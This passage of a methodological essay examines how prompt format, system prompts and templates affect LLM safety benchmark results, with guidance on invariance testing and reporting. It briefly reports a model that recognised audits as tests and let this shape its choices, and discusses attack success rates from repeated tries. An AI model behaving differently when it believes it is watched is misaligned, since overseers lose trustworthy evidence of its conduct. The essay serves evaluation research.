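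It also matters whether the new format gives the model a different task. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models scenarios about cultural values, all in the same form with two defensible options. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. Didenko and colleagues contrast this with STONIC, an earlier project that measured values through several kinds of task. In STONIC, a typical model's questionnaire answers had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with the values in its free-text replies.

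Switching from multiple choice to open answers also changed how models ranked on sycophancy. The effect of format on BBQ now looks smaller, since Gringras lowered that gap from 16.2 points to 4.8 in an October 2026 revision of the study. The sycophancy gap remains 19.6 points.

### Shifts that models share and shifts that they don't

Suppose three models refuse 80%, 70% and 50% of a set of harmful requests, and a new format raises their tendency to refuse by an average of 0.5 on the normal-curve scale. The table compares an equal shift for all three models with unequal shifts with the same average.

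| Model | Old format | New format, equal shifts | New format, unequal shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 91% (+0.5) | 85% (+0.2) |
| B | 70% | 85% (+0.5) | 94% (+1.0) |
| C | 50% | 69% (+0.5) | 62% (+0.3) |

With equal shifts, the order stays the same, but A's lead over B shrinks from 10 points to 6 because A has less room to rise. With unequal shifts, B overtakes A. The average refusal rate is about the same in both cases (82% and 80%), so an evaluator who reports only the average for each format would miss the difference.

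Two models change places when the difference between their shifts is larger than their original gap. A started 0.32 ahead of B on the normal-curve scale, but B moved 0.8 further than A, so they changed places. Near ties therefore reverse easily, and a strict system prompt can reorder even models that are far apart if only some of them follow it.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, express an observed result as the sum of a trait, an effect of the method and random error. If the method had the same effect on every model, it would cancel out of any comparison between them. But they also cite Hida and colleagues, who found that the phrasing of instructions and the choice of worked examples could completely reverse rankings for social bias. Describing that result requires adding a term to the sum for the interaction between model and method.

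A change that affects every model in the same way can still reverse their ranking if it affects only some requests. Suppose 20 of 100 requests ask for malicious code. Model A refuses 8 of these and 72 of the other 80, while model B refuses 2 and 76, so A refuses more overall, 80 to 78. If a new system prompt makes both models refuse all the code requests and changes nothing else, B refuses more, 96 to 92. This couldn't happen if a single trait determined the chance of refusing every request, because the model with more of that trait would be at least as likely to refuse each one. An evaluator relying on a common shift therefore has to check that the change has a similar effect across requests as well as across models.

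### Invariance before comparison

Measurement specialists disagree about how much an evaluator must establish before comparing scores. Sühr and colleagues take the strictest view in their 2026 position paper, that invariance is necessary for valid comparisons between populations. They argue that if invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the populations.

The argument for this view concerns what a reader can conclude from a score. Stewart and colleagues separate the data (the requests each model passed) from the claim that a higher-scoring model refuses harmful requests more consistently. A warrant must connect the two, in this case the assumption that one tendency to refuse drives the responses. Without it, a ten-point lead could come entirely from copyright requests, and a buyer worried about malware would learn nothing from it. Checking the warrant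 takes little extra work because the tests use item-level responses that many evaluators already have.

However, passing the test is not enough, because the test does not detect a shift common to all items. With a dozen models, a pass may also just mean that there was too little data to reveal a problem.

The strict rule also forbids some comparisons that seem justified. Suppose one model refuses 95 of 100 requests and another refuses 40, and an evaluator has reason to think that at most 20 of the requests work differently for the two models. Even if all 20 favoured the first model, they could explain only 20 points of the 55-point gap. Such a bound can support a ranking, though it doesn't give the exact difference in the trait.

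### Partial or approximate invariance

A more permissive view accepts that no two groups ever have exactly equal parameters. If enough items work alike across groups, they can set the common scale, and the analyst can estimate the remaining items' parameters separately for each group. Zhang and colleagues could compare languages on MultiJail because they chose nearly invariant items as anchors. Requiring exact equality would have ruled out that comparison.

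Whether partial invariance is enough depends more on the size and direction of the shifts than on how many items have them. Dhar and colleagues found that, for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty, translating capability tests changed the chance of a correct answer by an average of about 22 percentage points. Among items flagged for DIF, the average change was about 38 points. If 20 of 100 items shift by 38 points in the same direction, the total score changes by 7.6 points, but if 10 of them shift up and 10 shift down, the total stays the same.

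Once an item is freed, so that its threshold can differ between groups, it contributes almost nothing to the estimated difference between the groups' averages. Freeing requests for malicious code is sensible if a new system prompt changed their meaning. But if a tool for programmers will use that system prompt, the estimate then barely reflects the requests that matter most.

### The dispute in cross-cultural research

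Survey researchers have argued about the same problem for years, because scales of values and attitudes often fail invariance tests across dozens of countries. In 2023, *Sociological Methods & Research* published an exchange on whether this matters. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argued in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* that a failed test doesn't show that people in different countries understand the questions differently. They attributed much of the failure to the scales' fixed endpoints. When a country's average is close to an endpoint, its answers have little room to vary together, so the correlations between items shrink.

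Refusals have the same problem in an extreme form. If models refuse one request 50% of the time and another 59% of the time, the correlation between the two can be as high as 0.83. If the rates are 90% and 99%, it can't exceed 0.30, because there are too few non-refusals to overlap. A cautious system prompt that pushes refusal rates towards 100% would therefore weaken the correlations even if no request had changed meaning.

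Welzel and colleagues also argued that the better test of a scale is whether countries' scores relate to other national characteristics as theory predicts. In their view, a value index combines several components, which need not correlate in the same way in every country.

In reply, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues pointed out in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that factor models for ordered categories already deal with the endpoint problem, because they estimate correlations between hidden continuous quantities instead of the recorded answers. The threshold model for refusals is one of these models. They also objected that correlations with outside variables can't establish comparability, because interpreting those correlations already assumes comparable scores.

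The second objection also applies to safety. Suppose a benchmark's format gives every model from developer X ten extra points, and X's models also cause fewer incidents in use. Scores would still correlate with incidents, perhaps strongly, but they would overstate X's lead by ten points. The correlation would support using the scores to roughly predict incidents, but not to measure the gap between two developers.

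Robitzsch and Lüdtke go further in a 2023 article, *Why Full, Partial, or Approximate Measurement Invariance Are Not a Prerequisite for Meaningful and Valid Group Comparisons*. They argue that researchers can't decide from statistics alone whether an item that works differently across groups belongs in the comparison. If the difference is part of what the test should measure, removing the item makes the comparison less valid. On this view, an evaluator could keep all 100 requests, define safety as the average over them, and compare that average across system prompts, even though changing the system prompt affects results on the code requests more.

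Meuleman and colleagues seem right about the statistics, at least where models fail often enough for the threshold model to be usable. But Robitzsch and Lüdtke identify a choice that evaluators can't settle with an invariance test. An evaluator who compares averages over a fixed set of requests is reporting an index and has to justify which requests it includes. An evaluator who attributes the difference to a general tendency to refuse still needs evidence that the requests reflect that tendency in the same way across the models or formats being compared.

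### Prompt variants as a matter of reliability

In Lin's workflow, an evaluator checks prompt variants for reliability and tests invariance mainly when comparing models with each other or with people. Lin lists invariance as not applicable to a study of a single model.

This has a practical advantage, because checking whether five paraphrases give similar refusal rates takes only that model and some computing time. Lin also has a good reason to put reliability first, because a test whose result changes when the labels switch from "(A)" to "1." may be measuring the labels.

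Reliability and invariance are less distinct than they look, though. In classical test theory, two forms of a test are parallel if each respondent has the same true score on both and both have the same amount of error. Treating two prompts as parallel forms therefore assumes a strict kind of invariance. Lin partly concedes this by making an exception for systematically varied prompts. Similar overall scores are also weak evidence that two forms are parallel, because requests that became easier to refuse can offset others that became harder.

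### Formats as a sample to average over

Another approach is to sample several wordings and average the results, since any single wording is an arbitrary choice from many. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that evaluators who ignore this choice understate their uncertainty, and that collecting more items makes their confidence intervals more misleading.

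Suppose a model refuses 70% of 400 requests, and that its true rate varies between equivalent wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points. The sampling error from the requests is 2.3 points, and the total error is 5.5. Using 1,600 requests reduces the total error only to 5.1, because the error from the wording is still 5. Testing the original 400 requests in five wordings reduces the total error to 3.2.

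In Messing's safety data, three judges graded 141 replies from four models under several versions of the grading instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the instructions for less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently. With only one judge, as in Zhang's main analysis, that would appear as an effect of wording, so Messing's result may not conflict with the 24-point swing that Zhang found after rewording a judge's instructions. Neither result shows how much the wording of the requests matters, because the replies were the same throughout.

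Averaging makes sense only if the variants measure the same construct. According to Messing, this requires keeping the task or grading rubric, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method the same. Paraphrases can meet this condition, but multiple-choice and open-ended versions can't, and a neutral and a cautious system prompt probably don't either. Messing also counts the software around an agent as a prompt variant, which is harder to accept because one such pipeline in Gringras's experiment also changed the answer format by dropping the answer options from most of its sub-questions.

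According to Didenko and colleagues, the STONIC researchers were stricter and would combine results from different kinds of task only after showing that each task was reliable and covered enough of the construct, and that results on the same items carried over between tasks. Their data did not meet these conditions, so they reported each task separately. Averaging the results therefore depends on an assumption about the construct that supporters of strict invariance would want to test first.

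### The format as part of the product

A company that puts a chatbot on its website will run it with a particular system prompt, chat template and set of filters. It needs to know how that combination behaves, and a score from another format can at best predict that behavior. Confounding the model with the template is acceptable here because customers will always use the two together. The company can also estimate how often the system fails on the requests it expects without measuring a latent trait.

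Averages over many systems are a poor substitute for testing each configuration. In Gringras's study, the software around the models explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Yet splitting the sycophancy questions into parts made Claude Opus 4.6 much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less. Gringras therefore considers testing each configuration a minimum requirement.

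If the prompt is treated as part of the product, developers can also improve it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* suggests choosing a prompt that makes the model more or less ready to refuse, depending on how serious harmful help is compared with needless refusal. The right level would probably differ between a medical information service and a children's toy.

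However, the result applies only to the system tested. Real deployments combine a system prompt with conversation history, retrieved documents and tool outputs, all of which change over time. If the company rewrites its system prompt, it has to test again or argue that the old result still holds, which again raises the question of invariance.

### The format that an attacker would choose

Someone who wants harmful help can try one phrasing after another, so an average over them understates the danger.

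*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) shows how much testing a single version of a request can miss. The study tested models on request patterns, each filled with up to five different sets of names or other details. Apertus-70B gave an unsafe answer to 14.4% of the patterns with the first filling and to 25.8% with at least one filling, so the first filling alone missed 44% of the vulnerable patterns. Because the model always chose its most probable next word, the differences came from the text, not random sampling. The pattern also mattered, since every filling got an unsafe answer in 5.8% of patterns, compared with the 0.14% expected if failures had been independent.

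Over-refusal should not be judged by the worst format, because a person with a harmless question isn't looking for a phrasing that the model will refuse. Worst-case scores also rise with the number of tries.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. In one published comparison, the Generation Exploitation method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older method, GCG, on 31%. But the first figure counted a success if the best of 392 replies was harmful, while the second used one reply per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies.

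They then sent 160 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study of the same requests had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, also allowing about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, but the results suggest that much of that attack's success could have come from repetition.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose that attack success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. For example, an attack's success in the best of 392 tries is not worth comparing with another's success in a single try. The second is measurement validity, which requires that the observed rates accurately reflect the underlying quantities.

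A safety evaluation can lack validity because its requests don't test what they are supposed to. In a set about political activities, only one of ten requests was judged to clearly violate the policy being tested. MultiJail may have a milder version of this problem. When Zhang and colleagues checked its 315 requests, a language model rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

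The judge can also produce a difference where none exists. Suppose attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each system. On the first, it labels 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it labels 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%.

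These conditions don't involve a latent trait, so they apply equally to an average, a deployed system or a worst case. They require an evaluator to state exactly which quantity the score estimates, and that quantity determines whether invariance is needed.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Is invariance required? |
|---|---|---|
| One model is more willing to refuse in format 2 than in format 1 | Same harmful and harmless requests in both, judge checked in both, shifts spread across kinds of request | Across formats |
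| Model A is more willing to refuse than model B in one format | Requests that reflect one trait, and a lead that doesn't depend on items with DIF | Across models |
| A is more willing to refuse than B, each tested in its native format | Both models also tested in other layouts, with differences in their reactions smaller than A's lead | Across models and formats |
| A product is safe enough in a named deployment | The exact configuration, and requests weighted by expected use | No |
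| A resists attack better than B in the worst case | Same formats and number of tries, and checks on intent and judging | No |

For a single model, a non-significant test doesn't show that a format makes no difference. The evaluator has to choose a margin, such as 2 percentage points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin of zero. In the typical test by Zhou and colleagues, rewording changed the result for 26 of 370 requests. At that rate of change, the usual 90% interval extends about 2.3 points either side of the estimate, so 370 requests are too few to show that the difference is within 2 points, even if the measured difference is zero. An 80% chance of showing it would take about 1,500 requests.

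Two models, A and B, are easier to compare when both get the same prompts in the same format. If A leads B both with and without the items that show differential item functioning (DIF), the ranking doesn't depend on those items. If it does depend on them, the evaluator can still make a narrower claim, for example that A refuses more requests for malicious code.

Comparing models in their native formats requires the most evidence when the claim is about the models themselves. In Guo and colleagues' data, Llama 2 led Gemma 2 slightly, by about 0.14 on the normal-curve scale, when each model used its native template. The difference between the two models' template effects was much larger, so the lead could come entirely from the templates.

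A claim about a model's safety in deployment depends heavily on the mix of requests. Suppose a model refuses 50% of harmful requests about code and 90% of all other harmful requests. On a benchmark of harmful requests in which 20% concern code, its refusal rate would be 82%. If 60% of the harmful requests to a programming assistant concern code, the model's refusal rate there would be 66%, even with the same system prompt.

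For a worst-case score across formats, the evaluator also needs to measure a noise floor by repeating the original request as many times as there are alternative formats. An untested format could be worse, so the worst-case score is a lower limit on what a persistent attacker could achieve.

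## How to report sensitivity to prompt format

Readers can check whether a claim is adequately supported only if the evaluator describes the test in enough detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They looked for only two settings for ordinary benchmarks, the temperature and the maximum length of a reply, and three more for tests of agents. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

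For results reported by both a developer and an outside party, the outsiders' records had 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' had none. The data come from a collection of leaderboards and structured records, so a setting that a developer published only in a PDF may count as missing. But a record could pass the check for basic settings without giving the system prompt, the chat template or the judge's instructions.

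### What developers and benchmarks disclose

Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that accompany its new models, compare two prompt formats. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. In September Anthropic reported that the same kind of instructions had improved Mythos 5.1. The summary of each card describes this comparison in one sentence, with no figures and no mention of harmless requests, so a reader can't tell from it whether the instructions helped the model recognise harm or made it refuse more readily.

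The comparison matters to companies that build on these models. In its June card, Anthropic noted that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with the problem. A company that uses the API with its own system prompt can't assume it gets the same improvement.

Formats also differ in how much they look like a test. Anthropic reported that 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

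Published confidence intervals usually leave out the variance due to the prompt. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated the variance due to prompts, temperature and their interactions. OpenAI bases the intervals in its system cards on repeated attempts at the same problems, and warns that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, first used a panel of several judges. Since version 1.2 it has used a single judge, trained by MLCommons, that always labels the same reply the same way. This removes random disagreement, but the judge can still make the same mistake every time. (Messing works for MLCommons under contract.) HELM Safety is more open about individual items, which made Stewart and colleagues' audit of HarmBench possible through its published item-level results. But Reuel and colleagues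 say its parent project, HELM, covers only part of what a full evaluation record needs.

### Official guidance

Government guidance is more detailed, but it mostly concerns tests of capability. The fullest document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by NAAIMES, an international network that includes the UK and the US. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record the model version, provider, prompt templates, sampling settings and scoring configuration. It also asks them to run several trials per item, check the judge against human labels and keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge. It warns that a misconfigured chat template can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores.

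NAAIMES excludes refusal testing, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results, which cover most of what a safety benchmark does. It tells evaluators to keep their logs but not to publish them. It advises varying prompts to get the best performance out of a model, but has no step for repeating a test in several formats and reporting the spread of results.

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to cover other kinds of evaluation later. A separate NIST report used mixed models, a type of regression, to divide the variance in scores among its sources and estimate the difficulty of each item. The data came from 22 AI models on three capability benchmarks, but the method would also suit refusals. NIST's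 most recent draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), addresses the different question of how much AI adds to what people can do.

Researchers' advice comes closer to requiring a sensitivity test. In their checklist, Bean and colleagues advise benchmark developers to assess how format constraints affect performance and to include variations of the input.

### A reporting procedure

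The following steps combine this advice with the lessons of the earlier studies.

1. State the claim before running the test. "A refuses more readily than B" needs different evidence from "this product is safe enough to release", and the claim determines which formats belong in the test.

2. Publish the exact system prompt, chat template, sampling settings, length limit and judge instructions, with the versions of the model and judge. Weidener and colleagues set a good example in *RefusalBench*. They printed their 113-character system prompt in full and explained how it reached each provider. Anthropic's interface took it as a separate parameter, for instance, while OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, took it as the first message.

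3. Choose the formats in advance, and separate those that should be equivalent from those meant to change behaviour. Five wordings of a neutral system prompt can share an average, but a cautious prompt needs its own result. Weidener and colleagues froze their requests before testing any model, but partly chose their system prompt from pilot results. They decided against leaving it out because the models then differed more on benign requests. That extra variation is part of what a sensitivity report should show.

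4. Run the same requests on the same models in every format, and repeat one format several times to establish the noise floor. Evaluators who adjust a prompt should do so on separate requests. NAAIMES allows them to revise prompts to reduce refusals when they want to measure a model's full capability, but in a refusal test this would change the very behaviour being measured.

5. Have people label a sample of replies from each format, and compare the judge's error rates between formats.

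6. Release the result for every request, model, format and run, so that others can look for items that behave differently. If some replies are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can release the labels and give the full text only to vetted researchers.

7. Report the average, the range across formats, any changes in the order of the models and the worst case. Give the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests together. Worst-case scores also need a fixed number of tries, which Ulurmak and Kurban recommend setting in advance.

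8. Test for DIF if there are enough models. If there aren't, say that invariance is untested.

With many formats and outcomes, some differences will look significant by chance. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) therefore names its primary tests, corrects them for multiple testing and labels the rest exploratory. Its mixed models include a term for each prompt, because replies to the same prompt under different conditions are not independent.

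### How many formats to run

A pilot study can show how many equivalent formats an evaluator needs. Suppose that the variance in refusal rates, in squared percentage points, is 40 between models and 20 from the interaction between model and format. Another 10 is residual noise, which differs from run to run. With $n$ formats and one run in each, the generalizability coefficient from the sycophancy example is

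$$G=\frac{40}{40+(20+10)/n}.$$

The last column of the table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for the gap between two models.

| Formats | $G$ | Margin for a gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | ±15 points |
| 2 | 0.73 | ±11 points |
| 3 | 0.80 | ±9 points |
| 5 | 0.87 | ±7 points |
| 10 | 0.93 | ±5 points |

Going from one format to five raises $G$ by 0.30, and going from five to ten adds only 0.06. Five formats are therefore a reasonable choice for separating models that are far apart. Separating two models 5 points apart would take about ten formats, and reaching a $G$ of 0.90 would take seven.

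Repeating one format raises $G$ much less than adding formats does. Five runs in a single format reduce the residual from 10 to 2 but leave the interaction at 20, so $G$ rises only to 0.65. Even unlimited runs would bring it no higher than 0.67. Five formats with one run each require the same number of replies and raise $G$ to 0.87.

These figures depend on the models in the pilot. If the variance between models is 10 instead of 40, five formats give a $G$ of only 0.63. A pilot with few models also gives poor estimates of the variances, as happened with the five models in the sycophancy data. It's safer to try several plausible values for the interaction variance than to rely on one estimate.

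The calculation covers only averages over equivalent formats, not worst-case scores.

### A sample report

The report below describes an invented benchmark and three invented models.

> This test compares how readily models A, B and C refuse harmful requests. It does not cover deliberate attacks or any particular product. Each model received 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in its native chat template, at temperature 0, with a limit of 1,000 tokens per reply. The evaluator chose five equivalent wordings of a neutral system prompt before the test, plus one cautious prompt that should increase refusals. Each model also answered the harmful requests four more times under the first neutral wording. C refused the fewest harmful requests under every neutral wording. A refused more than B under three wordings and fewer under two. A's average lead of 3 points has a 95% interval from −3 to 9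 across wordings, with the requests held fixed, so the test does not establish which of the two refuses more. A refused more harmless requests than B under every neutral wording, by 5 points on average (2 to 8). People labelled 200 replies from each format, and the judge's error rates showed no clear change between formats. Three models are too few to test for differential item functioning, so invariance across models and formats is untested. The appendix contains all prompts, templates, judge instructions and item-level labels.
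>
> | Result | A | B | C |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | Harmful requests refused, average of five neutral wordings (range) | 83% (80–86) | 80% (76–85) | 63% (60–66) |
> | Harmless requests refused, average of five neutral wordings (range) | 9% (8–11) | 4% (2–6) | 3% (2–4) |
> | Harmful requests not refused under at least one of the five wordings | 27% | 36% | 49% |
> | Harmful requests not refused in at least one of five runs of the first wording | 19% | 23% | 41% |
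> | Harmful and harmless requests refused under the cautious prompt | 92% and 21% | 95% and 15% | 70% and 5% |

A is slightly stricter than B on average, but its lead ranged from 8 points under one wording to −3 under another, so an evaluator who had used only one wording could have ranked either model first. B also depends more on the wording. Its failure rate rises by 13 points when the evaluator varies the wording instead of repeating it, compared with 8 points for A.

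Reporting refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones shows how the cautious prompt affected the models. All three refused more harmful requests with the cautious prompt, but $d'$ changed by less than 0.1 for each, while the criterion fell by 0.2 to 0.8. The prompt therefore made the models more likely to refuse, but not noticeably better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

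### Cost and small pools of models

The sample test needs 9,600 replies, eight times as many as one run in a single format, and a judge has to grade them all. Messing found that the number of gradings rises much faster than precision. In a test with 141 AILuminate replies, using three judges and three wordings of their instructions reduced the standard error by 49% but required nine times as many gradings. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repeats required 120 times as many and reduced the error by only about 5% more. Most of the benefit came from adding judges.

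An evaluator with a small budget can run every request in one format and a random sample of the requests in the others. In a typical comparison by Zhou and colleagues, rewording changed the result for about 7% of requests. At that rate, a sample of 100 requests would measure the change in a model's refusal rate to within about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within 2.6. A sample of 100 is enough to detect a large effect, such as that of removing a chat template, but not to show that two formats are practically equivalent.

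The shortage of models is harder to fix with money, since a single evaluator may have access to only a dozen relevant ones. Several evaluators could pool their item-level results if they used the same requests, formats and judge, but there is little to pool at present. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 52% of the 181 groups that had results from several organisations, the results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for, but undisclosed differences in setup would also produce them.

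### Closed systems

An outside evaluator can't publish a hosted model's chat template, but the report can still give the messages sent, the interface, the provider, the model version and the date, and state that the template is unknown. The developer could address this limitation by running the same requests in the native template and in a plain layout, and publishing both results.

Like the template, the model that answers a query can be hidden from the evaluator. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its safeguards sent queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But safety benchmarks concentrate on those topics, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of the model, gives much higher figures. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity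 questions. On a test of long agent tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, and the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log entry instead of the reply.

Evaluators scored these replies differently. Artificial Analysis counted the older model's answers as part of Fable 5's score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Publishing both is better, and a safety report should also give separate counts for the model's own refusals, blocked requests and replies from a substitute model. The same care applies when comparing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a difference in their refusal rates would come from the safeguards.

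### Published formats as targets

Publishing the exact formats lets developers train their models on them or pick the version that happens to score best. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes, and published only the best score. Messing estimated how much a developer could gain this way if language models replaced the voters and cast as many votes as a new model typically receives. With one judge and one prompt, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 41 points on the ranking's Elo scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the gain to 7 points.

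Averaging across formats helps because a lucky result in one format counts for less. An evaluator can also keep some formats secret until the test is over and then publish them. To prove that the formats weren't changed, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash (a short code that would change if anyone edited the text) of the file listing them before the test. A model that does much better in the public formats than in the secret ones may have been tuned to the public ones. If training on many formats also improves refusals in the secret formats, the model has become more consistent, which is a real improvement.

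### The case for one standard format

A single standard format requires fewer test runs than several formats, keeps results comparable from year to year, and prevents evaluators from choosing a format that favours a particular model. NAAIMES says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that the need to standardise prompts depends on the purpose of the test. A common prompt seems the natural choice for a ranking.

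However, a standard format makes a model's reaction to that format a permanent part of its score. In the variance example, having more organisations repeat the same test raises $G$ above 0.57 only by averaging out noise. Developers also know exactly which text to optimise for.

Evaluators can get most of the benefits of both a fixed format and varied formats by running the standard format every time and adding four others. They can compare the standard-format results with earlier ones, and use the average over all five formats to compare models. If the standard-format results and the averages differ on which of two models refuses more readily, evaluators should report the difference and leave the models unranked.
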